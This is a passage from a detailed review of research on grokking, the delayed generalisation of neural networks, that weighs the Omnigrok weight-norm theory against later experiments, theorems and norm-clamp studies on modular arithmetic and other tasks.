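Enlarging a network's starting weights produces grokking on MNIST, but that doesn't explain why grokking occurs on arithmetic without this change. Liu and colleagues concede that their method is "a bit artificial" and look for an explanation in how much each task depends on learning a good representation.

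They tested this by blending each MNIST image with an ideal input that gives away the answer. For an image of a 2, every pixel of the ideal input has the value 2. The mixture was

input = m × (original image) + (1 − m) × (ideal input),

so the network saw the ordinary image at m = 1 and only the answer at m = 0. In the equivalent test on addition, the test loss had depended strongly on m. On MNIST, both losses barely changed with m, and they behaved alike. This supports their view that raw pixels are already a good enough representation. A better one might raise accuracy on digits from 95% to 100%, whereas in arithmetic it makes the difference between guessing and getting everything right.

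This is a sensible explanation of why the delay is so dramatic in arithmetic, but the experiment only partly supports it. Liu and colleagues used all 60,000 images, and they report that a large training set reduces or removes the delay even when the starting weights are large. They saw grokking when the network had only 1,000 images to learn from, and the experiment does not show whether raw pixels are still good enough in that case. A commenter on LessWrong also doubted that representation learning is the key to grokking.

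### Early reactions and the claim of universality

The researcher Marius Hobbhahn (2022) started the LessWrong discussion with *Paper+Summary*, the day after the paper appeared. He thought the insight very important but doubted that fixing the weight norm would make networks generalise on all tasks, a claim that sounded "too simple to be true". One of the paper's authors agreed, and added that they would be surprised if the result for modular arithmetic had much relevance to training large language models. A commenter had similar doubts because large models typically see each example once or a few times in a huge data set, whereas grokking experiments repeat a tiny data set for thousands of epochs.

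The author also narrowed the claim about the norm in reply to the objection about rescaling ReLU networks. The author wrote that solutions that generalise may exist at every large norm, but may make up a smaller share of the solutions there. On this reading, the experiments do not show that generalising requires a small norm.

The conference version of Omnigrok makes weaker claims than the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, Liu and colleagues present the mismatch between training and test loss as "the cause for grokking" and say that they can eliminate grokking on arithmetic. In the conference abstract, they call the role of the weight norm "a cause of grokking", leave out the elimination result, and add that the signals outside arithmetic are "sometimes less dramatic". In the body of the conference version, they still call the mechanism "the cause" in one place, but they describe grokking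 on images, reviews and molecules as "relatively weak" and their set-up as slightly non-standard. They leave open whether holding the norm fixed would help on ordinary tasks.

A later summary of Liu and colleagues' paper, on the website of their own institute, the Institute for AI and Fundamental Interactions, goes much further. It calls grokking "a universal feature of neural network training" and says the team produced "full grokking, on demand". Neither phrase fits the experiments, in which the researchers had to shrink the training sets and enlarge the weights to get effects that they called weak. Eric Michaud, one of the paper's three authors, spoke more carefully in the interview *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, saying, "We can grok on anything maybe, or maybe not."

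Zhu and colleagues make the universal claim more cautiously. They conjecture that grokking is a fundamental phenomenon hidden by normal training, and that cutting the data, enlarging the starting weights and weakening weight decay produce a slow-motion version of modern training. The long delay they found on film reviews is consistent with this. But these changes may alter the training process as well as slow it, so a delay that appears only under them doesn't show whether normal training has a shorter one.

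## Networks that generalise late while their weight norm grows

A network would contradict *Omnigrok* if its weight norm rose between fitting the training data and generalising. A net rise over the whole of training is consistent with the theory, which expects one in networks that start below the critical norm. With weight decay on, the norm usually falls, and *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* found that networks of the same design and settings generalise when it has fallen to nearly the same value each time. Most of the counterexamples come from networks trained without weight decay, or with something working against it.

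### Pushing the weights outwards on MNIST

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, repeated *Omnigrok*'s experiment on 1,000 handwritten digits, with starting weights eight times the standard size and weight decay of γ = 0.01. The network grokked as expected while its norm fell. Golechha then kept the weight decay but added a term to the loss that rewards large weights:

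new loss = old loss − δ × (sum of squared weights), with δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The network still generalised long after fitting its training images, but its weight norm kept rising and reached the hundreds. In the unmodified run, the norm had stayed below 100.

The coefficient δ matters despite being small because Adam magnifies tiny gradients, up to a limit set by its constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸. Once the gradient of the training loss is far below ε, the new term pushes each weight w away from zero by about 0.04ηw per step, while weight decay pulls it back by only 0.01ηw. At the learning rate η = 0.001, the weights would then double in about 23,000 steps.

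This result contradicts the premise that the norm must fall to a critical value before the network generalises. Golechha also concludes that weight norms do not cause grokking at all, but that doesn't follow. The norm may affect the length of the delay without having to fall, and experiments with a fixed norm test this more directly. The run also doesn't show that a network can grok without any slow force acting on its weights, because two such forces were present. The evidence is also thin. Golechha found the value of δ by manual search, and describes the loss as cross-entropy although the table of settings lists squared error. In the paper's work on film reviews, the norm fell in the usual way.

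Golechha proposes three other quantities to track instead of the norm:

- Activation sparsity is the share of a layer's neuron outputs that lie below a threshold, averaged over the training examples. It levelled off just before the network began to generalise.
- Absolute weight entropy is the sum of −|w| log |w| over a layer's weights. It is meant to be low when a few weights dominate, and it dropped sharply as the network generalised, in both MNIST runs.
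- Approximate local circuit complexity measures how much the output probabilities change when a random 10% of a layer's weights are set to zero. A small change suggests that the network does not depend on fragile details.

The fall in entropy in both runs is weak evidence that the weights became more concentrated. The function −x ln x peaks at x ≈ 0.37, so the entropy sum can fall either because typical weights shrink below that value or because they grow above it. Golechha did not intervene on any of the three quantities, so they may accompany generalisation without causing it. The closest thing to an intervention was a run with dropout, in which the delay in generalisation vanished.

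### Modular arithmetic without weight decay

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) report rising weight norms on modular arithmetic, the task on which grokking was discovered. They first trained a one-layer transformer on addition or subtraction modulo 113 until it grokked. They then used it as the teacher for a second network, the student, which learned the same operation modulo 107. The student's loss penalised both errors and departures from the teacher's output probabilities, a technique called knowledge distillation. Students trained using Adam without weight decay generalised while their norm rose continuously. They did so even when trained on 20% of the table, too little for networks without a teacher to generalise within 30,000 steps.

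Singh and colleagues argue that generalising solutions need not have smaller norms than the starting weights. They are right, but *Omnigrok* does not require a smaller norm for networks that start from standard weights, which usually lie at or below the critical norm. Many of the students also generalised with little or no delay, so there was little or no grokking to explain. The teacher's probabilities carry information that the correct answers lack, so a student may still be able to learn from its training loss after it gets every training answer right. Without a teacher, networks trained with plain Adam on 30% of the table did not grok within 15,000 steps, even though Singh and colleagues used a modified loss designed to avoid the rounding errors that often stall such runs. Their experiments show that weight decay is unnecessary when a trained network supplies the guidance, a narrower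 result than they claim.

Networks without a teacher provide better counterexamples. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which a network trained on modular addition without weight decay generalised late as its norm increased. In another case, from *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), Mehendale and Chopra trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons that square their inputs on 35% of the table for addition modulo 97. With squared-error loss and weight decay of 0.01, the network fitted the training data at about step 9,100 and reached 95% test accuracy at about step 12,600.

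Removing the weight decay did not change when this network generalised. Raising it to 0.1 delayed generalisation slightly, to step 13,400. *Omnigrok*'s formula predicts that removing weight decay makes the delay infinite and that raising it to 0.1 cuts the delay to a tenth. Without weight decay, the norm of the first layer grew from about 158 at the start to 731 by step 20,000 and 1,252 by step 100,000.

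This is direct evidence against the premise that weight decay controls how soon a network generalises, though the grokking was mild. The delay was well under half the time spent memorising, and test accuracy had already reached 37% by step 10,000. The result also depends on the loss function. When Mehendale and Chopra trained the same design with cross-entropy and a higher learning rate, raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 brought generalisation forward from step 10,100 to step 2,300.

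Weight decay can also affect whether a network groks at all, even where grokking doesn't require it. In the very small networks of *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained on addition modulo 10, the share of runs that grokked rose from 20% without weight decay to 90% with γ = 0.1, then fell to zero with γ = 1.

### Two networks with the same starting norm

Another objection is that a smaller norm may not be enough to remove the delay. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, tested this using the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task well on its own.

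To find such a subnetwork for addition modulo 67, they trained a full network until it had grokked, deleted the 60% of weights with the smallest absolute values, and returned the remaining weights to their original random values. Then they trained this sparse network. Its test accuracy rose almost together with its training accuracy. Subnetworks taken from the full network before it had grokked never generalised fully.

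Deleting weights also lowers the norm, so the sparse network might have generalised faster for the reason *Omnigrok* gives. To test this, Minegishi and colleagues scaled all the full network's starting weights by the same factor, so that its norm matched the sparse network's. The scaled network took much longer to generalise than the sparse one. A second control, which matched the sum of the absolute weights, was also much slower. Sparsity alone did not explain the difference either, since networks pruned to the same degree by four other methods, before any training, did no better than the full network.

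The control shows that a given starting norm is not sufficient for fast generalisation, but it does not show that networks can generalise without a fall in the norm. The L2 norm of every network in the comparison, including the sparse one, fell as test accuracy rose, and all of them ended at similar values. The result may also be compatible with *Omnigrok*'s account, in which the critical norm depends on how the network represents its inputs. A network that had already grokked determined which weights to keep, so the sparse network may have started closer to a good representation and therefore had a different critical norm. Even under this explanation, the starting norm alone cannot predict the delay.

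Minegishi and colleagues also took a network that had only memorised and searched for weights to delete, leaving the others unchanged. After 2,000 epochs of this search, test accuracy averaged 92%, while ordinary training with weight decay reached 100% by epoch 1,400. The experiment is good evidence that a memorising network already contains most of what it needs to generalise. It doesn't rule out a falling weight norm as the explanation, because each deletion also lowers the norm.

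### Other penalties and a theorem about the delay

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with penalties on other properties of the weights, including the L1 norm and the nuclear norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and penalising it favours sparse solutions, in which many weights are zero. The nuclear norm is the sum of a weight matrix's singular values, which are the amounts by which the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The rank of the matrix is the number of singular values that are not zero, so penalising the nuclear norm favours low rank.

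A small network trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97 grokked with either penalty, as it did with a penalty on the L2 norm, and weaker penalties led to longer delays. With the L1 penalty, the L2 norm increased after memorisation while the network went on to generalise. This is a more serious problem for *Omnigrok* than a growing norm in a network that generalises promptly, because here the norm grew during the delay.

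To explain the common pattern, Notsawo and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

f(w) = g(w) + β h(w),

where w stands for all the weights, g is the training loss, h is the penalty and β is its strength. They assume plain gradient descent with learning rate η. They also assume that near the starting weights w_0 the loss is steep enough, relative to its height, to lead to a good fit close by. More exactly, 4g(w_0) must be less than r²χ, where χ is the smallest value of ‖∇g‖²/g within a distance r of w_0.

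Their theorem then divides training into two phases, provided that η and β are small enough. In the first, the training loss shrinks by at least a roughly constant factor per step, and the weights stay within distance r of where they started. The penalty hardly matters. In the second, the gradient of the training loss has become so small that the penalty takes over. If the best solutions for f include some that fit the training data perfectly, the penalty comes within about δ/2 of its lowest value among perfect fits, apart from an error of order ηβ, after a further

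Δt = D² / (ηβδ) steps.

Here D is the distance from the weights at the end of the first phase to the nearest minimum of f, and δ is the chosen precision. The delay is therefore of order 1/(ηβ), so halving either the learning rate η or the penalty strength β doubles it.

It is safer to treat Δt as an upper limit on the number of steps needed, although the theorem gives it as the exact number. Suppose a single weight is at a distance D from zero and only an L1 penalty acts on it. The weight moves by ηβ at every step and reaches zero after D/(ηβ) steps, which is fewer than the formula gives when D is large compared with δ. In Notsawo and colleagues' own experiments, the time to generalise likewise grew in proportion to the distance rather than its square. The dependence on 1/(ηβ) is the same either way.

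This is *Omnigrok*'s two-phase picture, in which the network fits the training data quickly and then drifts slowly under a weak penalty. *Omnigrok* uses the squared L2 norm as the penalty, whereas Notsawo and colleagues allow any suitable penalty h. They drop the claim that generalising solutions are found at a particular L2 norm but keep the explanation of why generalisation comes late. The theorem does not involve test data, so it predicts grokking only if the solutions with the lowest penalty are also the ones that generalise.

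### A task that weight decay alone cannot solve

Whether the smallest weights that fit the training data also generalise depends on the task. In *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), Tiberiu Musat trained the model ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits it. Starting from (−1, 1), the model fitted the example in about 10 steps, and weight decay then took a few hundred more to bring it close to (1, 1), the weights that add any two numbers correctly. Weight decay finds the right rule here because the smallest weights that fit the example treat both inputs equally, as addition does.

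Suppose that the correct rule is to copy x₁ and ignore x₂, and that the only training example is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, with the answer 2. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit. The fit with the smallest L2 norm, about 0.89, is (0.8, 0.4), which is wrong. The fit with the smallest L1 norm is (1, 0), the correct rule, and its L2 norm is 1. A model that moves from the wrong solution to the right one lowers its L1 norm from 1.2 to 1 while its L2 norm rises.

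Sparse recovery is the same problem on a larger scale. The task is to find a list of n unknown numbers, mostly zeros, from N measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the unknowns, with known weights. Notsawo and colleagues used 100 unknowns, 5 of them non-zero, and 30 measurements. With far fewer measurements than unknowns, infinitely many lists match the measurements exactly. For suitable measurements, such as random ones, the correct list is the matching list with the smallest L1 norm. Training with a weak L1 penalty (η = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁵) soon produced a list that matched the measurements, but found the correct list much later.

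Weight decay cannot do this in a model that learns the list directly, however long it trains. The gradient of the training loss can only change the model in directions that the measurements detect. In all other directions, weight decay shrinks the initial values towards zero, and nothing replaces them with the correct ones. Notsawo and colleagues prove that the final error is at least as large as the part of the correct list that the measurements cannot detect. With 30 random measurements of 100 unknowns, that part averages 70% of the list's squared length.

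When they started this model from large weights and used only weight decay, the test error did drop abruptly late in training as the L2 norm fell, but it levelled off far from zero. They call this "grokking without understanding", a phrase from earlier work on linear models. The curve resembles grokking, but the model never learns the answer, so a late drop in test loss does not establish that a network has generalised.

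The impossibility result applies only to the direct model. Notsawo and colleagues also wrote each unknown as a product of two or more weights, which turns the model into a simple deep network. Starting from large weights, this version grokked with weight decay alone and came much closer to the correct list. With small starting weights it needed no penalty, and with more than two weights per unknown the delay disappeared. Each weight in a product receives a gradient proportional to the other weights in it, so large products grow quickly and small ones hardly move, which favours sparse lists.

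Weight decay on the factors of a product acts as an L1 penalty on the product itself, because if a = uv, the smallest possible value of ½(u² + v²) is |a|. Mehendale and Chopra note that weight decay on two matrices similarly penalises the nuclear norm of their product. In a network with several layers, weight decay may therefore favour sparse or low-rank solutions as well as small weights, so the experiments with other penalties do not show that weight decay works by a separate mechanism.

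### Does falling rank cause generalisation?

If a preference for low rank can produce grokking, memorising networks might fail to generalise because their rank is too high. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) links grokking to a fall in the rank of the weight matrices. Mehendale and Chopra tested whether that fall causes generalisation or follows it.

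They measured effective rank, which depends on how evenly the singular values are spread. A matrix with k equal singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of k. They trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, of which 29 grokked. All had memorised the training data by step 250, but they reached 95% test accuracy anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of a matrix in the middle of the network fell fastest about 900 steps after the network reached 95%, however late that was. The decline began earlier, when test accuracy averaged 34%, and more than a third of it happened before accuracy reached 95%. This timing rules out the fall in rank as part of memorising, but because the fall overlaps with the rise in test accuracy, it doesn't show whether one caused the other.

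Mehendale and Chopra therefore limited the rank of this matrix from the start. They wrote it as a product of two thinner matrices, whose shared dimension sets the product's maximum rank. Because the product form itself changes how a network trains, they compared each limit with a product of unrestricted rank. The average times below include only the runs that grokked.

| Rank limit | Runs that grokked | Average step at 95% test accuracy |
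|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| Product, no limit | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,300 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,400 |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |

The finished network needs only about 13 directions of this matrix, so limits of 16 or more still allow its solution, but they did not make generalisation happen earlier. Similar limits on the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. Each setting had five runs, which differed widely, so the slower averages are uncertain, but the limits clearly made grokking less reliable.

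Mehendale and Chopra conclude that falling rank is "a signature of grokking rather than its cause". Their results rule out the idea that a network generalises sooner if its rank is low from the start. They are less decisive about a gradual preference for low rank, because a strict limit restricts the network before it has fitted the training data, whereas the penalty in Notsawo and colleagues' theorem has little effect until then.

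Mehendale and Chopra tried a nuclear-norm penalty on the smaller network with squared neurons. It reduced the effective rank of the first layer from about 116 to 79 well before generalisation, but delayed generalisation from step 12,700 to step 16,200. Tripling the penalty prevented learning altogether. The generalising solution in this network is not low-rank, since reproducing its outputs to within 10% takes at least 122 of the 128 available directions. The result therefore need not conflict with the grokking that Notsawo and colleagues obtained from the same kind of penalty. Their theorem guarantees generalisation only when the penalty favours a property that the generalising solution has, and this penalty favoured low rank.

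## Experiments that hold the weight norm fixed, and laws for the length of the delay

*Omnigrok* argued informally that grokking is a fast fit followed by a slow drift. Later work proved versions of this argument, derived a formula for the length of the delay from it, and tested it by fixing the weight norm at chosen values.

### Proofs that weak weight decay gives two phases

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, studied gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. With weight decay γ, the weights w move according to

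dw/dt = −∇F(w) − γw,

where F is the training loss. They proved what happens as γ approaches zero. Over any fixed stretch of time, the weights follow the path they would take without weight decay, and they settle at a point that fits the training data. In a network with more weights than it needs, such points form a continuous surface. After a time of order 1/γ, the weights start to drift along this surface towards a smaller norm.

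Weight decay pulls the weights straight towards zero, which would usually take them off the surface. The training gradient pushes them back, so only the part of the pull that lies along the surface has a lasting effect. The drift stops where no small move along the surface would lower the norm, though the norm may be smaller elsewhere on the surface.

Boursier and colleagues illustrated this with a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, with half its entries hidden from the model. By time 1, the model had fitted the visible entries with a matrix whose singular values were too large. At around time 100, all but three of the singular values began to decay, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the hidden entries. γ was 0.001, so the predicted timescale 1/γ was 1,000.

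The proof assumes a smooth loss, which formally excludes ReLU networks, although a small ReLU network behaved the same way in their experiments. It also assumes that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay. This excludes networks trained with cross-entropy on data they can classify perfectly, because their weights keep growing. Much of the work on modular addition uses this set-up. Notsawo and colleagues' theorem describes the same two phases for other penalties. Neither result shows that the test loss improves during the drift.

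Boursier and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, regression tasks cannot grok without weight decay. *Omnigrok*'s molecule network seems to be a counterexample, since it predicted a number and improved late with no weight decay (γ = 0). The late improvement may have depended on some property of the optimiser that gradient flow leaves out.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved the whole sequence, including the late generalisation, for ridge regression. This is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. Their model has m weights and learns from n examples, with m larger than n. The correct answers come from another linear model of the same form. (Lyu, Jin and colleagues had earlier proved a sharp late transition for certain neural networks with very large starting weights, in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*.)

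As in sparse recovery, the training gradient acts only in directions that the examples detect, here at most n of them. In the other m − n directions, the random starting values distort predictions on new inputs until weight decay removes them. It shrinks them by a factor of 1 − ηγ per step, so the squared error they cause falls by a share of about 2ηγ per step. For normally distributed inputs, the number of steps needed to bring the test error down to ε is at least

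ln[(m − n)ν² / (8mε)] / (2.02 ηγ),

where ν² is the variance of the starting weights. In the main experiments, n = 100, m = 1,000, ν² = 1, η = 1, γ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01. The bounds then give roughly 1,500 steps at most for fitting the training data and about 12,000 at least for generalising.

The theorem requires noise-free answers, bounded inputs and a number of examples that grows with 1/ε². Under those conditions, it confirms *Omnigrok*'s predictions that the delay is inversely proportional to the weight decay and grows with the logarithm of the starting scale. *Omnigrok*'s teacher-student experiment used only one large starting scale. Xu and colleagues varied the scale in ridge regression and found that the delay grew logarithmically, as predicted.

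The test in their experiments is much easier to pass than the one in the theorem. At the settings above, a model that outputs zero for every input has an average squared error of 0.001, below the passing threshold of 0.01. A model could therefore pass without learning the rule, and the experiments measured how long the random starting weights took to fade. The same objection applies to their ReLU network, which had to learn to output zero everywhere, because weight decay alone can achieve that. The theorem remains the clearest proof that grokking can happen in a model with fixed features, but it doesn't cover tasks where the network has to discover the right features.

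### A formula for the delay

The most detailed formula comes from a group in Hanoi around Truong Xuan Khanh. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, from March 2026, gives the delay, up to a constant factor, as

(1/r) ln(V_mem / V_post).

Here V_mem is the squared weight norm when the network has memorised its training data, V_post is the squared norm after it has generalised, and r is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks per step. This is *Omnigrok*'s ln(w_0/w_c)/γ with measurable quantities in place of w_0 and w_c. The group derives upper and lower bounds of this form, but its proof assumes the link between norm and generalisation, namely that any network with a squared norm clearly above V_post has a higher test loss than the final network. This assumption cannot hold for all weights of a ReLU network, because rescaling its layers can raise the norm without changing any output.

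The group checked the law on 293 training runs: 258 on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. In the arithmetic runs, one-layer transformers trained on half of the table. The most direct test of the logarithm used 49 runs with seven moduli from 53 to 127. The measured delay fell from 2,086 steps at the smallest modulus to 585 at the largest, while the formula's value fell only from 1,679 to 1,004. The formula therefore understates how much the delays differ, but it orders them well, with a correlation of 0.91 across runs.

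Other comparisons are less favourable:

| Change | Measured effect | Effect according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 1 to 0.1 | time to generalise grows about 6-fold | about 10-fold if the norms stay the same |
| Learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 | time to generalise grows about 120-fold | 20-fold if the norms stay the same |
| Multiplication instead of addition, modulus 97 | delay grows about 3.5-fold | about 1.2-fold at the same shrinkage rate |

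The paper attributes the longer delays on multiplication to the larger norm ratio, but the logarithm of that ratio is only about a fifth larger than for addition. For weight decay, it notes that the norms themselves changed, which accounts for part of the discrepancy.

The fitted shrinkage rate also doesn't support the group's conclusion that AdamW speeds up the contraction. The group compared the rate, about 0.14% per step, with ηγ, which was 0.1%. But ηγ is the rate at which weight decay shrinks the weights, and the fitted rate is for their squares, which weight decay shrinks twice as fast, by 0.2% per step. The measured contraction was therefore slower than weight decay alone would produce, presumably because the training gradient was pushing the weights outwards.

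Because V_post is known only after a network has generalised, the group also tried estimating it from the first 100 steps after memorisation. Across 60 runs with the same settings, the predicted delay was off by 35% on average, and too long in 57 runs. The actual delay varied by only about 19% between runs, so the average of a few earlier runs would probably have been a better estimate. The method could still be useful when no earlier runs exist.

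The sparse parity runs had no delay, and their norms rose after memorisation. This agrees with the theory, in which a delay occurs only if the norm falls.

### Holding the norm at different values

In June 2026 the Hanoi group tested the role of the norm more directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on 40% of the addition table modulo 59, with weight decay γ = 1. Without the norm held fixed, the network reached 90% test accuracy when its weight norm had fallen to about 54.6, which can be called its natural norm.

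They then repeated the training with a norm clamp. From a fixed step after memorisation, they rescaled all the weights after every training step so that the norm stayed at a chosen multiple, ρ, of the natural norm. Each condition had 16 runs of up to 30,000 steps, and the same 16 random starts and data splits served for every condition. The table gives the median number of steps to reach 90% test accuracy:

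| ρ | Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at every norm, but far more slowly at the larger ones. At ρ = 1.30 and the lower learning rate, a few of the 16 runs had not generalised after 30,000 steps, so the last median in that column is slightly too low. Holding the norm at its natural value barely changed the timing from ordinary training, which suggests that the repeated rescaling does not itself cause the delay.

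The times roughly follow an exponential law,

T = C e^(kρ), with k ≈ 7.5,

so each additional 10% of the natural norm about doubles the time. In a finer sweep, the law fitted well at nine values of ρ from 0.85 to 1.25. Networks trained with moduli 41, 53, 59 and 71 gave similar values of k, between 7.1 and 7.9.

The law holds only over a narrow range. At ρ = 1.30, networks trained with modulus 59 needed about 70% of the predicted time, and those trained with modulus 41 needed 39%. At ρ = 0.85, networks trained with modulus 31 memorised but did not generalise within the budget, possibly because the norm was too small for them to express the solution efficiently. For a network held at twice its natural norm, the law would predict a wait about 1,800 times as long, but the delay grows more slowly than the law predicts above ρ = 1.25, so any such extrapolation is unreliable. *Omnigrok*'s image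 experiments, with starting weights up to nine times the standard size, lie far outside the tested range.

The paper doesn't discuss it, but weight decay had almost no effect in the clamped networks, because each rescaling undid the shrinkage. The training gradient must therefore have moved them to the generalising solution. If the loss was cross-entropy, as is usual for this task, a plausible reason is that a network that cannot enlarge its weights can still lower its training loss by finding a direction that produces larger logits for the correct answers at the same norm. A larger norm already gives larger logits and so a weaker gradient, which might explain the longer wait. But Adam partly compensates for weak gradients, and the group leaves deriving the exponential law to future work.

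### What remains of the critical norm

These results contradict the idea that a network must reach one critical norm before it can generalise. They support *Omnigrok*'s broader claim that large weights delay generalisation and agree with its clamp experiment on modular addition.

The fixed-norm experiments also suggest that the rising side of *Omnigrok*'s U-shaped test loss may partly reflect how long the networks were trained. Liu and colleagues measured the test loss at each norm after training had settled, but a network with a clamped norm can look settled for thousands of steps before it generalises.

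The natural norm depends on the training settings. In unclamped networks it was about 49 with γ = 3, 55 with γ = 1 and 63 with γ = 0.3. A critical norm that depended only on the task and the network should not vary with γ. The Hanoi group interprets the natural norm as simply the value the network has reached by the time it generalises.

In the same measurements, the unclamped network with γ = 0.3 generalised at a norm of about 63. This undermines the group's claim that no weight decay setting reaches the norms of 63 to 71 at which its clamped networks were slow. The group's comparison included only γ = 1 and above. The group does accept that holding the norm low may be equivalent to stronger weight decay.

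The experiment also corrects the group's earlier view that freezing the norm prevents grokking. At ρ = 1.30 and the lower learning rate, no network generalised before step 20,000, the limit in their earlier experiments, but networks trained for longer did eventually generalise. The group has not ruled out that a network with a large enough norm would never generalise.

Rescaling the norm once had little effect. When the group set it to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its natural value and then let training continue normally, the norm soon returned to its ordinary course, and the time to generalise stayed within about 15% of usual. *Omnigrok*'s formula predicts much the same, because at ηγ = 0.001 weight decay takes only about 260 steps to undo a 30% increase, and the whole run takes roughly 4,000.

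### Layer normalisation and architecture

The total weight norm can influence timing only if it affects what the network computes. Many transformers contain layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, so scaling up the weights before such a layer has little effect on the output.

To test this, the Hanoi group trained one-layer attention models with and without layer normalisation. With layer normalisation, the total norm at which the model generalised varied by 15–17% as they changed the amount of training data. The norm of the unembedding, the final matrix that produces the logits, varied by only 3–5%. No layer normalisation follows this matrix, so its norm still sets the scale of the logits. But holding the unembedding norm above its usual value delayed generalisation by at most a factor of two, and holding the norm of an earlier part of the network had a comparable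 effect.

Without layer normalisation, the total norm again had a strong influence. The median time rose from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 6,608 at ρ = 1.00 and 73,966 at ρ = 1.15. The exponential form therefore held in a second architecture, but the exponent k was about 15, twice the value for the simpler network. An extra 10% of norm made the wait nearly five times as long. The experiment offers no single norm that could serve as a control in the many transformers that use layer normalisation.

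On sparse parity, the norm at which networks generalised depended on the amount of training data, and holding the norm at a high value had the same effect as weakening the weight decay. The group suspects that parity has many generalising solutions with different norms, while modular addition has close to only one.

Architecture affects the delay less when researchers match the other settings. On modular addition, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* found mean delays of 45,600 steps for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of fully connected layers, and 50,800 for transformers, a difference of 11%. This doesn't conflict with the two values of k, which measure how strongly each network responds to a change in its norm.

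*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* also reports the norm at generalisation for five networks, with one run each. The values varied by 14.5%, compared with the 1–2% that the Hanoi group found when changing only the amount of data. Two networks with different activation functions generalised at the same norm, although one took 6.9 times as long, so the norm at generalisation does not determine the delay.

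### Effective learning rate and spectral entropy

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, argue that the important quantity is the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. On this view, large weights delay grokking because each step changes their direction less, so the network learns new features more slowly. Lyle and colleagues showed that raising the effective learning rate speeds up feature learning.

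The clamp experiment can roughly separate the two explanations. Raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.30 reduces the relative step size by a factor of about 1.5, but at the lower learning rate it made generalisation take 19 times as long. Raising the learning rate eightfold, which should change the relative step size much more, made generalisation only 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast. In this network the effective learning rate evidently matters, but it cannot explain most of the effect of the norm. The comparison is less informative about networks with layer normalisation, where the size of the weights affects the relative step size but hardly affects the output.

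The Hanoi group had itself proposed a different quantity two months before the clamp paper. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over different directions. They took the outputs of the last hidden layer on 512 training examples and computed the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which give the amount of variation in each of d directions. With p_i as the share of variation in direction i, the normalised spectral entropy is

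H = −(Σ p_i ln p_i) / ln d.

H equals 1 when the variation is the same in every direction and 0 when all of it lies in one direction. In ten transformers trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, H fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to about 0.61 when the networks generalised, which took 14,360 steps on average.

To test whether this fall matters, Truong and colleagues mixed 10% of another example's hidden representation into each example's own at every training step, which kept the entropy higher. Networks then took 19,420 steps on average to generalise. The mixing might also have changed the weight norm, so in a further experiment they rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the unmixed networks. In the 28 of 30 runs that generalised, generalisation came at step 22,664, which was 8,304 steps later than normal.

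The norm-matched test is good evidence that two networks with the same norm can generalise at very different times, but weaker evidence that entropy causes the difference. Mixing examples corrupts the information the network uses to answer, which could slow learning regardless of any change in entropy, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out such side effects. Matching the norm also seems to have lengthened the delay beyond what mixing alone caused, so the norm may have contributed.

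A fall in entropy is not sufficient for generalisation either. In an MLP trained on addition modulo 41, H dropped to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. In the transformers, the fall closely tracked the growth of the periodic patterns that the finished network uses to add. Entropy may therefore be a sign that the solution is forming, without separately affecting when the network generalises.

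### Conflicts between the group's papers, and an outside test

The Hanoi group produced the delay formula, the exponential law and the entropy test, but its papers disagree on basic observations. In the March paper, the squared norm of a transformer trained on addition modulo 97 fell from about 3,900 after memorisation to about 300. In the April paper on entropy, the norm of a transformer with the same size, task, learning rate and weight decay grew and then levelled off before the network generalised. One known difference is that the training set was 50% of the addition table in March and 20% in April. The March formula predicts no delay if the norm does not fall, yet the April networks took more than 14,000 steps to generalise.

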